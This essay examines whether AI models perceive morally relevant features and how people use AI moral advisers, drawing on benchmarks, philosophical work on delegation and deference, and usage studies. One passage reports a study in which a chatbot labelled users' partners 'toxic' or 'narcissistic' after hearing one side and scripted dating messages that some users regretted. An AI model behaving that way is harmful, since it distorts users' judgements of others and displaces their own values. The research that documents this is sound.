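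In his essay, Lazar writes that moral sensitivity in short written cases "basically seems solved", though he allows that the test may not be demanding enough. He also claims in the summary that models beat humans, including philosophers, at identifying morally relevant features. The evidence for this is weak. In the 2025 study, some models beat the lay answers on the published cases. Philosophers answered only the new cases, on which no model was significantly better than the lay people at identifying these features. MORPH-1K had no human participants.

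### How the three results can all be true

Irrelevant material can change a model's verdict without changing which features it notices. This could explain why the distractor study seems to show that such material changes a model's moral judgement, while MORPH-1K seems to show that it barely matters. For example, a model might list the danger to customers and the colleague's possible illness both with and without a story about a foul smell. In one case it might give more weight to the illness and advise talking to the colleague, and in the other give more weight to the danger and advise reporting them. MORPH-1K would count this as stable because the model listed the same features, but the distractor study would record a change because the advice differed.

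| Test | What the researchers measured | What they compared it with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues | Quality of the features identified, and four later steps | Selected lay answers | Three of six models did worse at identifying features in 12 new cases |
| Distractor study | Choices and judgements | The same model without a distraction | Unpleasant stories often changed them, mostly in small models |
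| MORPH-1K | Content of the features identified | The same model without noise | Content stayed similar in eight models |

The difference may also come from the models or from how they answered. MORPH-1K used much stronger models and had them reason at length, while the distractor study allowed only three tokens, or pieces of text, for each choice between two actions. Reasoning reduced the effect of distractions in that study, so it may explain part of the difference. A researcher could separate these explanations by asking the same models for both the features and a verdict on the same cases.

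Another reason the 2025 study is compatible with MORPH-1K is that it compared models with people, whereas MORPH-1K compared each model with itself. A model that overlooked illness in every case would be perfectly stable but consistently worse than an observant person. The stability result is therefore evidence that models pick out what matters only if they did well on the original cases, and the evidence that they did comes from earlier comparisons with people, mostly involving older models.

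These results are fairly encouraging for people who write long, rambling messages. A current model will probably find the relevant facts in such a message if their importance is reasonably plain, though it may give them the wrong weight. None of the three tests focused on facts that look trivial until somebody connects them, which unperceptive people are likely to include by accident when they ask for advice.

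### Marking models against experts' criteria

Stability does not show whether a model found the right features. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *MoReBench* by having 53 experts, with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, write 23,018 marking criteria for 1,000 cases. An answer might gain marks for considering a particular person's interests, or lose them for recommending something illegal. Each criterion had a weight from −3 to 3, and another expert reviewed every set of criteria.

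Chiu and colleagues then had an AI judge check which criteria the models met, mainly in the reasoning they produced before their final answers. On average, the reasoning met 52.7 per cent of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations, 47.9 per cent of those for weighing them against one another, and 81.1 per cent of those for avoiding harmful advice. In one case about using AI for mental health support, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to consider the patients.

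Scores for identifying considerations ranged from 32.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69.1 per cent for the larger of two Qwen models. Some of this spread may have little to do with moral sensitivity. Companies such as OpenAI often release only a summary of a model's reasoning, which may leave out considerations the model covered. Longer reasoning also has more chances to meet a criterion, and small models sometimes scored higher than larger ones from the same company.

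It is also unclear what a good score would be. For 30 of the cases, two groups of experts wrote answers of about 500 words that were meant to be high quality. These averaged 0.53 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A good answer evidently need not cover everything another expert considers important, and an adviser who tried to might be hard to follow.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the original comparison was unfair because the experts had listed criteria for a good analysis, while the models had written an analysis. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write criteria too, and used the same AI judge to measure how much of the experts' content those criteria covered. The table gives the results for 100 cases, alongside each model's score for an ordinary answer.

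| Model | Experts' content covered by the model's criteria | Score for an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models can clearly identify more of what might matter than their ordinary answers include. But the small models did almost as well as the leading ones, which makes the high scores less impressive. Llama 3.2 3B, whose choices shifted so much after an unpleasant story, covered 81.2 per cent of the experts' content. Either listing moral considerations is fairly easy, or the judge accepted general criteria as matches for specific ones. A second set of experts' criteria for the same cases would help show which, because its overlap with the first set would give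 a human score to compare with the models' scores.

Zhu and Lazar also counted considerations that only the models or only the experts raised. In 100 cases, chosen because the experts seemed to have the most unique points in them, the models had 5,748 such considerations and the experts had 2,542. A point counted only if both a similarity measure and GPT-5.4 classified it as unique. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 11 models compared, and it had the highest ratio, with 4.4 unique considerations for every one from the experts. The next highest ratio was 2.9. GPT-5.4's lead may be real, but a judge from outside the group would have made the result more convincing. More considerations are also not always better, since an adviser can bury the important one in a long list.

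The models scored poorly partly because of the experts' criteria. Zhu and Lazar found that 44 per cent of these criteria broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general, and that rewriting those that did raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. The pessimistic reading of the original results therefore looks too strong, at least for models given a well-prepared case and clear instructions.

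People seeking advice seldom give such instructions. The worker asks whether to report her colleague, so she gets something like the ordinary answer and may never see considerations the model would have listed on request. She could first ask what might matter in a case like hers and then ask what to do, but she would still have to judge which considerations apply to her colleague.

The cases in *MoReBench* averaged 195 words and never exceeded 393, well under the 500 words in Lazar's remark about short descriptions.

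### Short clips of first-person video

Video leaves more of the selection to the model, because even a few seconds contain many details that nobody included for their moral relevance. EgoNormia, a 2025 benchmark by MohammadHossein Rezaei and colleagues, tests models on what a person in a scene should do, using video filmed from that person's point of view. According to Zhu and Lazar, the leading models performed far worse than humans. Researchers still use the benchmark to test new systems, including a method of reasoning about video in *Act2See* (2026).

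Lazar objects that EgoNormia relies heavily on multiple-choice questions, which assume that each scene has a right answer. He and his colleagues found many scenes ambiguous. The options also help the model, as a written case does, because an option such as "step back to give her room" suggests that someone in the scene needs room.

Lazar's group labelled 190 video clips for its own benchmark, *NoRA* (2026). Annotators worked from five seconds of film and recorded facts from the camera wearer's point of view, describing what was visible and avoiding words such as "rude" or "irresponsible". They then linked the facts to reasons for acting, usually of one of seven kinds, including safety, privacy, politeness and cooperation. Separating these steps helps show whether a model missed a fact or saw it but failed to recognise its importance. In the worker's office, for example, a model might overlook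 the hand on the desk, or report it but draw no conclusion from it.

The test requires models to produce their own analysis instead of picking an option. But the benchmark has no human baseline, so a low score might reflect the difficulty of the clips, and a high score might be no better than most people's. Lazar says his group cannot make definitive claims about how well models reason about norms in video. The group has started training models on such analyses, and he reports promising early signs but no results.

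Someone has also selected each five-second clip, choosing a moment when the camera wearer has something to decide and cutting out the hours before and after it. The colleague's illness showed in small signs spread over several weeks, so no five-second clip could contain them all. A system might describe every clip correctly and still fail to connect an early departure in March with an unsteady walk in April.

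### Noticing without being asked

In all these tests, the researchers told the model that it had a moral question to answer or features to find. Blum's example of the subway carriage shows how much this helps. It never occurred to John to offer his seat to the woman with the shopping bags, but if a researcher had asked him which features of the carriage called for moral attention, he would probably have mentioned her at once. He could therefore do well on MORPH-1K or *NoRA*.

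An adviser is partly spared this harder task, because they know from the advisee's question to look for something. But the question may direct their attention to the wrong place. For example, someone who asks for help wording a reference for a former employee may reveal that the reference would be dishonest, without asking about honesty. A helpful adviser would notice this while working on the wording.

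Lazar suggests a way to test for something similar. Researchers could take records of real work by AI agents and choose those in which something morally important happened. People would identify it first, with help from other AI systems, and the researchers would then see whether a model could find it alone. They would also need to include many records in which nothing morally important happened, because otherwise a model that raised a moral concern about everything would get full marks.

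Suppose a model passed such a test. Lazar already writes that today's systems "by all appearances" have the perceptual abilities that moral skill requires. A more cautious description is that they have a functional equivalent, meaning something that does the same job, whether or not it works the same way or involves any experience. The difference between the two descriptions may be small if moral perception in humans is quick inference from background beliefs, as some philosophers think. It is larger on McDowell's account, because he holds that a kind person who sees that somebody needs help is thereby moved to help. A model that lists the need has not shown that it is moved in this way. Lazar makes a related distinction between recognising reasons and being disposed to act on them, and says that his group has mostly studied recognition.

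Stable answers are not enough to show even functional equivalence. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model would look perfectly stable on MORPH-1K if it produced the same generic list for every version of a case. To rule this out, researchers would have to change a relevant fact as well as irrelevant ones. If they removed the appointments and the unsteady walk from the worker's message, a model that had been responding to those details should put less emphasis on illness, while a model that always suggests illness would produce the same list.

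Either kind of model would lead the worker to think of illness, so she might not care which one she had. But the difference would matter if her colleague were healthy and careless, because the generic list would still suggest illness, and she could not tell from the answer that nothing in her message supported it.

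## Delegating moral and personal choices to AI

So far the worker has only asked an adviser whether to report her colleague. She could also let an AI system decide for her, or let it send reports to her manager whenever its analysis supported doing so. Philosophers have proposed artificial moral advisers, AI systems meant to give moral advice, for several such roles. If she describes her circumstances badly, how well such a system could serve her depends on how much of the choice she hands over.

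### Four degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting another person or a system make a choice, either once or as a standing arrangement. It ranges from looking up a fact, which hardly counts as delegation, to giving a system permission to act, which counts fully. The table shows what Joyce could delegate when deciding about her father.

| What Joyce hands over | Example | What she still has to notice | What the system has to pick out |
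|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact | "How much does a sheltered flat cost?" | That the fact matters | Very little |
| Finding questions and considerations | "What should I think about before he moves?" | Which suggestions fit her father | What usually matters in such cases |
| The verdict | "Should he move?" | Every relevant fact about him | Which reported facts matter and which are missing |
| Standing authority to act | The system arranges his care without asking her each time | When the arrangement stops serving him | When there is something to decide, and what bears on it |

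People who describe things badly may do better to ask an AI for considerations before they ask for a verdict, even though a verdict looks easier to ask for. A verdict depends heavily on the description, so if Joyce leaves out her father's weight loss, the AI will judge the case without it. She can get a list of considerations by saying only that he is old and lives alone, and if the list mentions weight, she can go and look at him again.

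People who give an AI standing authority to act don't have to describe the situation again each time. A system that orders the father's groceries could detect that he has stopped buying meat and arrange for a nurse to call, even if Joyce had noticed nothing. But his groceries won't show that he is lonely. Joyce also has to notice if the arrangement goes wrong, and she is less likely to notice if she delegated the job so that she could stop watching.

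### An adviser that works from declared values

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, start from everyday failures, such as when someone who cares about the environment throws a cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of. They propose software that would gather facts from her surroundings and tell her which option best fits her moral criteria. It could find her a restaurant that serves only vegetarian food or pays its staff adequately. If she shared it with her partner, it could take his values into account too when she booked a table for two.

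Giubilini and Savulescu model their adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all non-moral facts, can keep them all in mind at once, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer would give everybody the same answer, but their adviser would give conditional answers, such as "if you want to reduce animal suffering, you ought to go to that restaurant". They think this would respect users' autonomy, because each user would decide what counts as moral.

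Even an adviser that collects its own facts, rather than relying on the user's description, needs some way to tell which are relevant. In Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal, the user's values determine this too. If someone declares a concern for animals but forgets to mention wages, the adviser may recommend a restaurant that has good animal welfare standards but underpays its waiters. The business students who overlooked half of their own aims would have given such an adviser incomplete instructions.

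As a partial remedy, Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the adviser could ask users what they consider right in various circumstances, offer them a range of criteria, and work out rules from their answers. This would help people who can recognise a value but would not have listed it. Their examples are still much easier than the worker's problem, because an adviser can look up a restaurant's menu but has no published list of which colleagues are ill.

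Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, object that such an adviser works well only for people who already have the right values. It gives users no reason to question their values, and they may feel that they finished their moral work when they set it up. If it stops working, they will be no better at judging than they were before they had it. Giubilini and Savulescu would have moral experts build in limits to prevent clearly immoral advice, but these limits would not teach users anything.

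A user could fairly reply that she wants her cup recycled and never asked for a better character. The same reply is less convincing from the worker, who will deal with many troubled colleagues and won't stop to consult an adviser about each one.

### A Socratic assistant

In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a system that would question its users instead of instructing them. As Rodríguez-López and Rueda describe it, this Socratic assistant would supply evidence, clarify concepts, check the logic of users' arguments, test whether their judgements were ethically plausible, make them aware of their limitations, and advise them on how to carry out their decisions. It would not take a moral position of its own.

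Rodríguez-López and Rueda call the assistant an artificial moral expert, and they defend the idea of moral expertise against several objections. Some philosophers deny that there are objective moral truths. Rodríguez-López and Rueda answer that we can rank judgements about films or novels without objective truths, and that we recognise experts in economics although their work involves value judgements. They add that moral philosophers disagree, but so do doctors and lawyers, and that such disagreement is a reason to consult more than one expert. They leave open whether a machine can understand anything. A user can still come to understand an ambiguity in her argument when the machine points it out, whether or not the machine understands it.

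Landes and colleagues also favour a Socratic design, and base their case on two ways of learning from other people. When it starts to rain, Rahij can tell Sonja, in which case her belief depends on his reliability, or he can point to the window so that she sees for herself. Landes and colleagues call the first deference and the second inspiration, and want artificial advisers to provide inspiration.

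Inspiration can help even when the advisee describes her situation poorly. The ceiling on right answers applies to an adviser who works out a verdict from her message, but an adviser who gets her to look again may lead her to a fact that neither of them had in mind. In another of Landes and colleagues' examples, Rahij has a running joke with Sonja, a biologist, that she messed up the statistics in her new paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. A chatbot that asks Joyce whether her father is eating properly might help her in the same way, even if it asks everybody the same question.

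Sonja would usually laugh at the joke and forget it. If a colleague trained in statistics asked whether she had run the right tests, she would probably check. Landes and colleagues conclude that users must trust an adviser enough to think about its questions, but not so much that they simply obey. They also note that a question can convey a verdict, as in "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" This example suggests that users could defer to a Socratic assistant, although Rodríguez-López and Rueda think they could not, because it never tells them what to do.

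The assistant's neutrality is doubtful too, because somebody has to decide which questions it asks. An assistant that always asks about animals and never about waiters will influence where people eat. Volkman and Gabriels, in *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023), reject the idea of AI as a self-contained oracle and stress that people have so far improved morally by discussing things with each other. They propose several AI interlocutors trained in different traditions of wisdom. If two of these asked Joyce very different questions, she might realise that neither set was neutral, though answering both would take her longer.

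### Accepting a moral verdict without understanding it

Many people will skip the questions and ask for the answer. They may then fail to understand why the answer is right, as the philosopher Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but not that she understands why. To understand, Eleanor would need to be able to explain the reasons in her own words and draw the right conclusions about similar cases.

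Suppose an adviser correctly tells the worker to talk to her colleague before reporting him. If she does not understand why, the advice corrects only that choice, and she may report the next colleague, whose work is suffering because his mother has died. Understanding the reasons might also have led her to start noticing other causes of bad work.

Landes and colleagues collect further objections to moral deference. Robert Howell thinks that someone who becomes vegan only because a philosopher friend says it is right lacks the character that her behaviour suggests. Iskra Fileva thinks people owe it to their communities to use their own moral judgement. In her view, a community that thinks together is more likely to find its mistakes, and members who only defer are free-riding on the others.

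In *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge* (1999), Karen Jones defends some deference to other people's moral judgment. She describes Peter, who lives in a cooperative household and is bad at recognising prejudice in people who apply to join. He has good reason to trust housemates who are better at it, even when he cannot see what they object to. The argument from description is about people with poor perception like Peter's, and deferring helps him. But his housemates could judge the applicants directly. If he had described the applicants to an absent adviser, he would probably have left out the remarks that worried his housemates, because those remarks had not seemed wrong to him.

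Rodríguez-López and Rueda accept that moral understanding is valuable, but think it is also a fault to care about nothing else. When a matter is urgent, it may be wise to follow a trusted adviser without understanding the reasons. They also mention a man who often decides later that his own reactions were wrong, but comes to endorse his friend's reactions after a couple of days. This gives him evidence that his friend's judgement is better than his own. Few people keep track of a chatbot's advice in this way.

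The colleague's interests also matter. He would probably rather have someone ask him a kind question because they were advised to than have someone report him after thinking it through alone. Hills's argument therefore gives the worker a good reason to ask for an explanation, but a much weaker reason to ignore a correct verdict.

### Whether a machine can stand behind its advice

Robert Sparrow objects to the adviser itself in *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral* (2021). Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, and that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of whoever makes it. For example, a woman who nursed her own father for six years might tell Joyce, "You need not give up your job." The woman knows what she is asking Joyce to accept, and Joyce can hold her responsible for the advice. A chatbot can produce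 the same sentence, but it has never looked after anybody and has nothing to lose if the advice is wrong.

This objection applies mainly to advice that relies on the speaker's authority. It hardly matters who asks Joyce whether her father is eating, or who finds a contradiction in her reasoning. People also learn from moral arguments in books without knowing how the writers lived. But Sparrow's view explains why Joyce might want advice to forgive her brother to come from someone who has had to forgive a brother herself.

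In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025), the philosopher Matthieu Queloz argues for a limit on delegation to AI that does not depend on the adviser's life. Truths about geography fit together, so if Joyce should believe that Paris is west of Prague, everyone else should too. A language model can use the connections between such truths to fill gaps in what it has learned. Queloz thinks truths about values fit together much less well, because values can conflict without any system that settles the conflict. On his view, what Joyce should do therefore depends more on Joyce herself, and she can leave less of her deliberation to a machine.

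Muriel Leuenberger used this argument against personalised moral advisers and in favour of general ones. Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, develops her idea but concludes that the argument limits both kinds. In Joyce's case, a general adviser could explain that her father would be safer in a care home and freer in his own house, but if Queloz is right, general knowledge may not settle whether safety or freedom matters more. A personalised adviser could predict from Joyce's past which she would choose. But she wants to know which she should choose, and she may regret some of her past.

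Utilitarians, who think that only welfare matters in the end, would deny that values conflict in the way Queloz describes. Even if values do conflict in this way, many requests for advice involve no deep conflict. For example, the colleague's illness gives anyone in the office much the same reason to talk to him first. Queloz's argument therefore gives people a good reason to settle hard conflicts themselves, but not to refuse an adviser's help with ordinary mistakes.

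### Personal choices with unfamiliar outcomes

Moral mistakes usually harm somebody else, which is one reason to accept a correct verdict even without understanding it. In a personal choice, such as where to live or what work to do, a mistake does much of its harm to the person choosing, and her own wishes help determine the right answer. Some choices are both moral and personal. Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* imagines Ann and Greg, a couple in their early thirties who dearly want a family but believe that having a child would harm the environment. They are considering adoption or having no children. An adviser could estimate a child's effect on emissions, but if Ann has never been a parent, she cannot tell the adviser what being one would be like for her.

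The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such choices transformative in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, and some change what they care about. Having a child often does both. To use decision theory, Ann needs a value for each outcome, but Paul argues that she cannot yet know what value parenthood would have for her. Practical perception would not fill this gap in her description, because that value is not something she could perceive in her present situation.

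Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa reply in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that people can still form reasonable expectations about such experiences, for instance from what others tell them. Suppose an adviser has reports from 100 parents who were much like Ann before they had children. Seventy rate their lives at 80 out of 100 and the other 30 rate theirs at 30, for an average of 65. Similar people who stayed childless average 60. Ann could use these figures without knowing what parenthood is like, just as patients choose operations they have never had.

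However, the parents rated their lives by the values they have now, and Ann may care more about work and travel than they do. If their lives would average only 50 by her present values, while the childless lives still averaged 60, then having a child scores higher by the parents' values and remaining childless scores higher by hers. With more reports, both averages would be more precise, but Ann still would not know which to use. Paul suggests that she instead ask whether she wants to discover the life and the new preferences that parenthood would bring, a question she cannot answer from other people's reports.

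Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, raises a similar problem for personalised AI advisers, which could base their advice on either who a user is now or who she aspires to be. Suppose Ann says she wants work to matter less, but her calendar shows she works every weekend. An adviser that learned her values from her behaviour would help her keep working that way. One that relied on what she said she wanted might push her towards a life she likes only in theory.

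In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Queloz adds the political objection that personalised advice can turn injustice into a private challenge. Suppose Ann hesitates because childcare would cost more than she earns. An adviser devoted to her personal growth might help her to budget and be patient without ever mentioning that other parents are campaigning for cheaper nurseries. She probably wouldn't notice the omission, because she had described the problem as her own.

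### An adviser that is always present

All these advisers rely on the user to ask for advice, unless they have standing authority. Landes and colleagues discuss a proposal by Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen for an adviser that would monitor the user's body, mental states and surroundings, and warn her of anything that might impair her moral judgement. With a camera and an earpiece, a similar system could tell John on the train that the woman standing near him looks tired. Unlike better answers to questions, this could help people who never ask for advice because they have not noticed a problem.

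It would also interrupt them often. Suppose John goes through 500 distinguishable moments in a day, and five of them call for moral attention. If the system picks out four of those five and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the other 495, he will get about 24 alerts, only four of them worth hearing. He may soon start to ignore them. With a stricter setting, the system might pick out three of the five and wrongly flag 2 per cent of the rest, giving him about 13 alerts. A larger share of these would be worth hearing, but he would miss two important moments instead of one.

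Whoever chooses the setting decides how many tired passengers it is acceptable for John to overlook. They also decide what the system looks for. If the worker's employer supplied it, it might flag every late arrival but never flag that someone looks unwell. She could reject alerts she disagreed with, but that would not help her with problems the system never flagged. Over time she might take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing was wrong.

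Such a system also needs a continuous record of moments its user might prefer to keep private. It would record when she loses her temper, whom she avoids and which temptations she gives in to, because it would have to warn her about these things. A company, an employer or a court could use that record for many other purposes.

Queloz proposes three political constraints on personalised advisers. Protection from domination should come first, people should be able to publicly contest the norms the system applies, and some civic burdens should not vary with personal preference. Public challenges would help when the system fails to alert its user to something, because outsiders could examine what it leaves out even if the user could not. But they would not protect the people around the user, whose illnesses and arguments the system would record whether or not they agreed.

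### How people use moral advice from AI

Experiments suggest that people are fairly willing to follow a chatbot's moral advice. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* reports a 2023 study in which language models gave inconsistent moral advice from one prompt to the next. People who read the advice tended to follow it, although they did not believe it had swayed them. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, published the same year by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, describes an experiment of this kind. Participants read an answer from ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one person to save five, and then judged such a case themselves. Most said they would have made the same judgement without the advice.

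In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), Krügel and colleagues later tested whether giving reasons makes people more likely to follow advice. Participants followed advice without reasons as readily as advice with reasons, whether the researchers attributed it to a chatbot or a moral adviser. The researchers suggest that advice offers people an easy way to escape from a dilemma.

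If they are right, explanations alone will not make users think about a verdict in the way Landes and colleagues hope. But the participants had not asked for advice, the dilemmas did not affect their lives, and the researchers had described the cases for them. Someone with a real problem has more reason to examine the adviser's explanation, but also more reason to want to avoid the decision.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what people do outside experiments by using language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Both lead researchers worked at Anthropic. The team looked for three risks: that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, that the user left value judgements to it, and that the user left value-laden decisions or actions to it. They rated each risk as absent, mild, moderate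 or severe. For value judgements, "moderate" meant that the user regularly relied on the chatbot to judge right and wrong, and "severe" meant that the user systematically handed over moral judgement.

For each risk, between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations contained a severe case. At least one of the three risks was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Software development accounted for about 40 per cent of all conversations, so an average over all conversations is a poor estimate of how often people who want personal advice let the chatbot decide.

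Users who let the chatbot make value judgements for them often asked whether they were in the wrong, and rarely disagreed with the answer. The chatbot called partners and relatives "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. Users who let it decide what to do often asked for complete messages to send to someone they were dating. In one group of conversations, the chatbot supplied the exact wording, the emojis and instructions such as to wait three or four hours before replying.

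Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about one in 5,600. Some users regretted sending messages that the chatbot had drafted, and made comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no sign in that week's conversations that a user had adopted a moral judgement that was not truly their own. But they could detect either harm only if the user realised it and said so in the same conversation, so the true figures for both are probably higher.

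The classification also has limits. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a mild case could still be rated moderate. A high rating also does not show that the advice was bad, since someone who lets a chatbot decide whether to leave a violent partner may receive the right answer.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe risks more favourably than average. Their ratings were well below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Sharma and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase was due to new models and how much to changes in who gave ratings or what they were willing to discuss.

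The study provides only indirect evidence on whether the people who most need advice get the least from it. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and the three risks became more common as vulnerability increased. People in great need therefore seem more likely to hand over their choices. The study did not measure how well they described their circumstances, so it cannot show whether they received worse advice.

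### Whether reliance weakens perception

Someone who hands a choice to an AI also loses a chance to practise choosing. Shannon Vallor argues in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) that people acquire moral skills through repeated practice under the right conditions, and warns that technology can take this practice away. She thinks these skills matter for their own sake, because without them we would be "diminished as creatures". Eisikovits and Feldman make a similar argument in *AI and Phronesis* (2022) about routine judgements, such as deciding who deserves a loan. If Aristotle was right that people become practically wise by making many small judgements, automating these will leave people less prepared for large ones.

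Defenders of AI advisers reply that the loss depends on how people use them. Joyce may think harder about her father after a chatbot questions her than she would alone. Landes and colleagues cite research in which professional Go players improved after studying how AI systems play. However, Go players can find out whether a new move works, while someone who copies a chatbot's moral judgement gets much less feedback.

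Losing a skill is not always harmful. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. On their account, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. People do need practical perception for these things, so the navigation example gives little reason to think that losing it would be harmless. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's view that AI can more easily help people act as if they had a special form of intelligence than truly enhance them. John could give up his seat every time his earpiece told him to and still fail to notice, without it, that someone needed the seat.

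Rodríguez-López and Rueda dismissed the fear that advice turns people into "moral cripples" because no data supported it. There is still little direct evidence about moral judgement, but a study of doctors has since tested a similar claim about perception. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four centres in Poland where experienced doctors had begun to use AI in some colonoscopies. The system marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor looks.

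The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier patients and 22.4 per cent of the later ones, a difference of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If reliance on the system caused the drop, doctors may have become less watchful within months.

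But the researchers did not assign the two periods at random. The later patients may have had fewer growths, and the doctors may have been busier, although the difference remained after statistical adjustment for some other factors. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors would have recovered if they had stopped using the system.

The comparison with moral perception is loose. No test can confirm that somebody has overlooked an unfairness in the way a laboratory can confirm that a growth is an adenoma. The doctors were highly practised and had a lot of skill to lose, whereas John has rarely noticed tired passengers. Being told about fifty of them might teach him what to look for. The system in the study was also more like the always-present adviser than a chatbot, because it pointed things out while the doctors were looking, without being asked.

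People listing their aims do better if they write their own list before seeing anyone else's. Similarly, an always-present adviser might reduce the risk by giving John a few seconds to notice the woman before mentioning her. To test this, researchers could give some people an adviser that speaks at once and others one that waits. After six months, they would take away the advisers and show everyone the same film of a crowded carriage.
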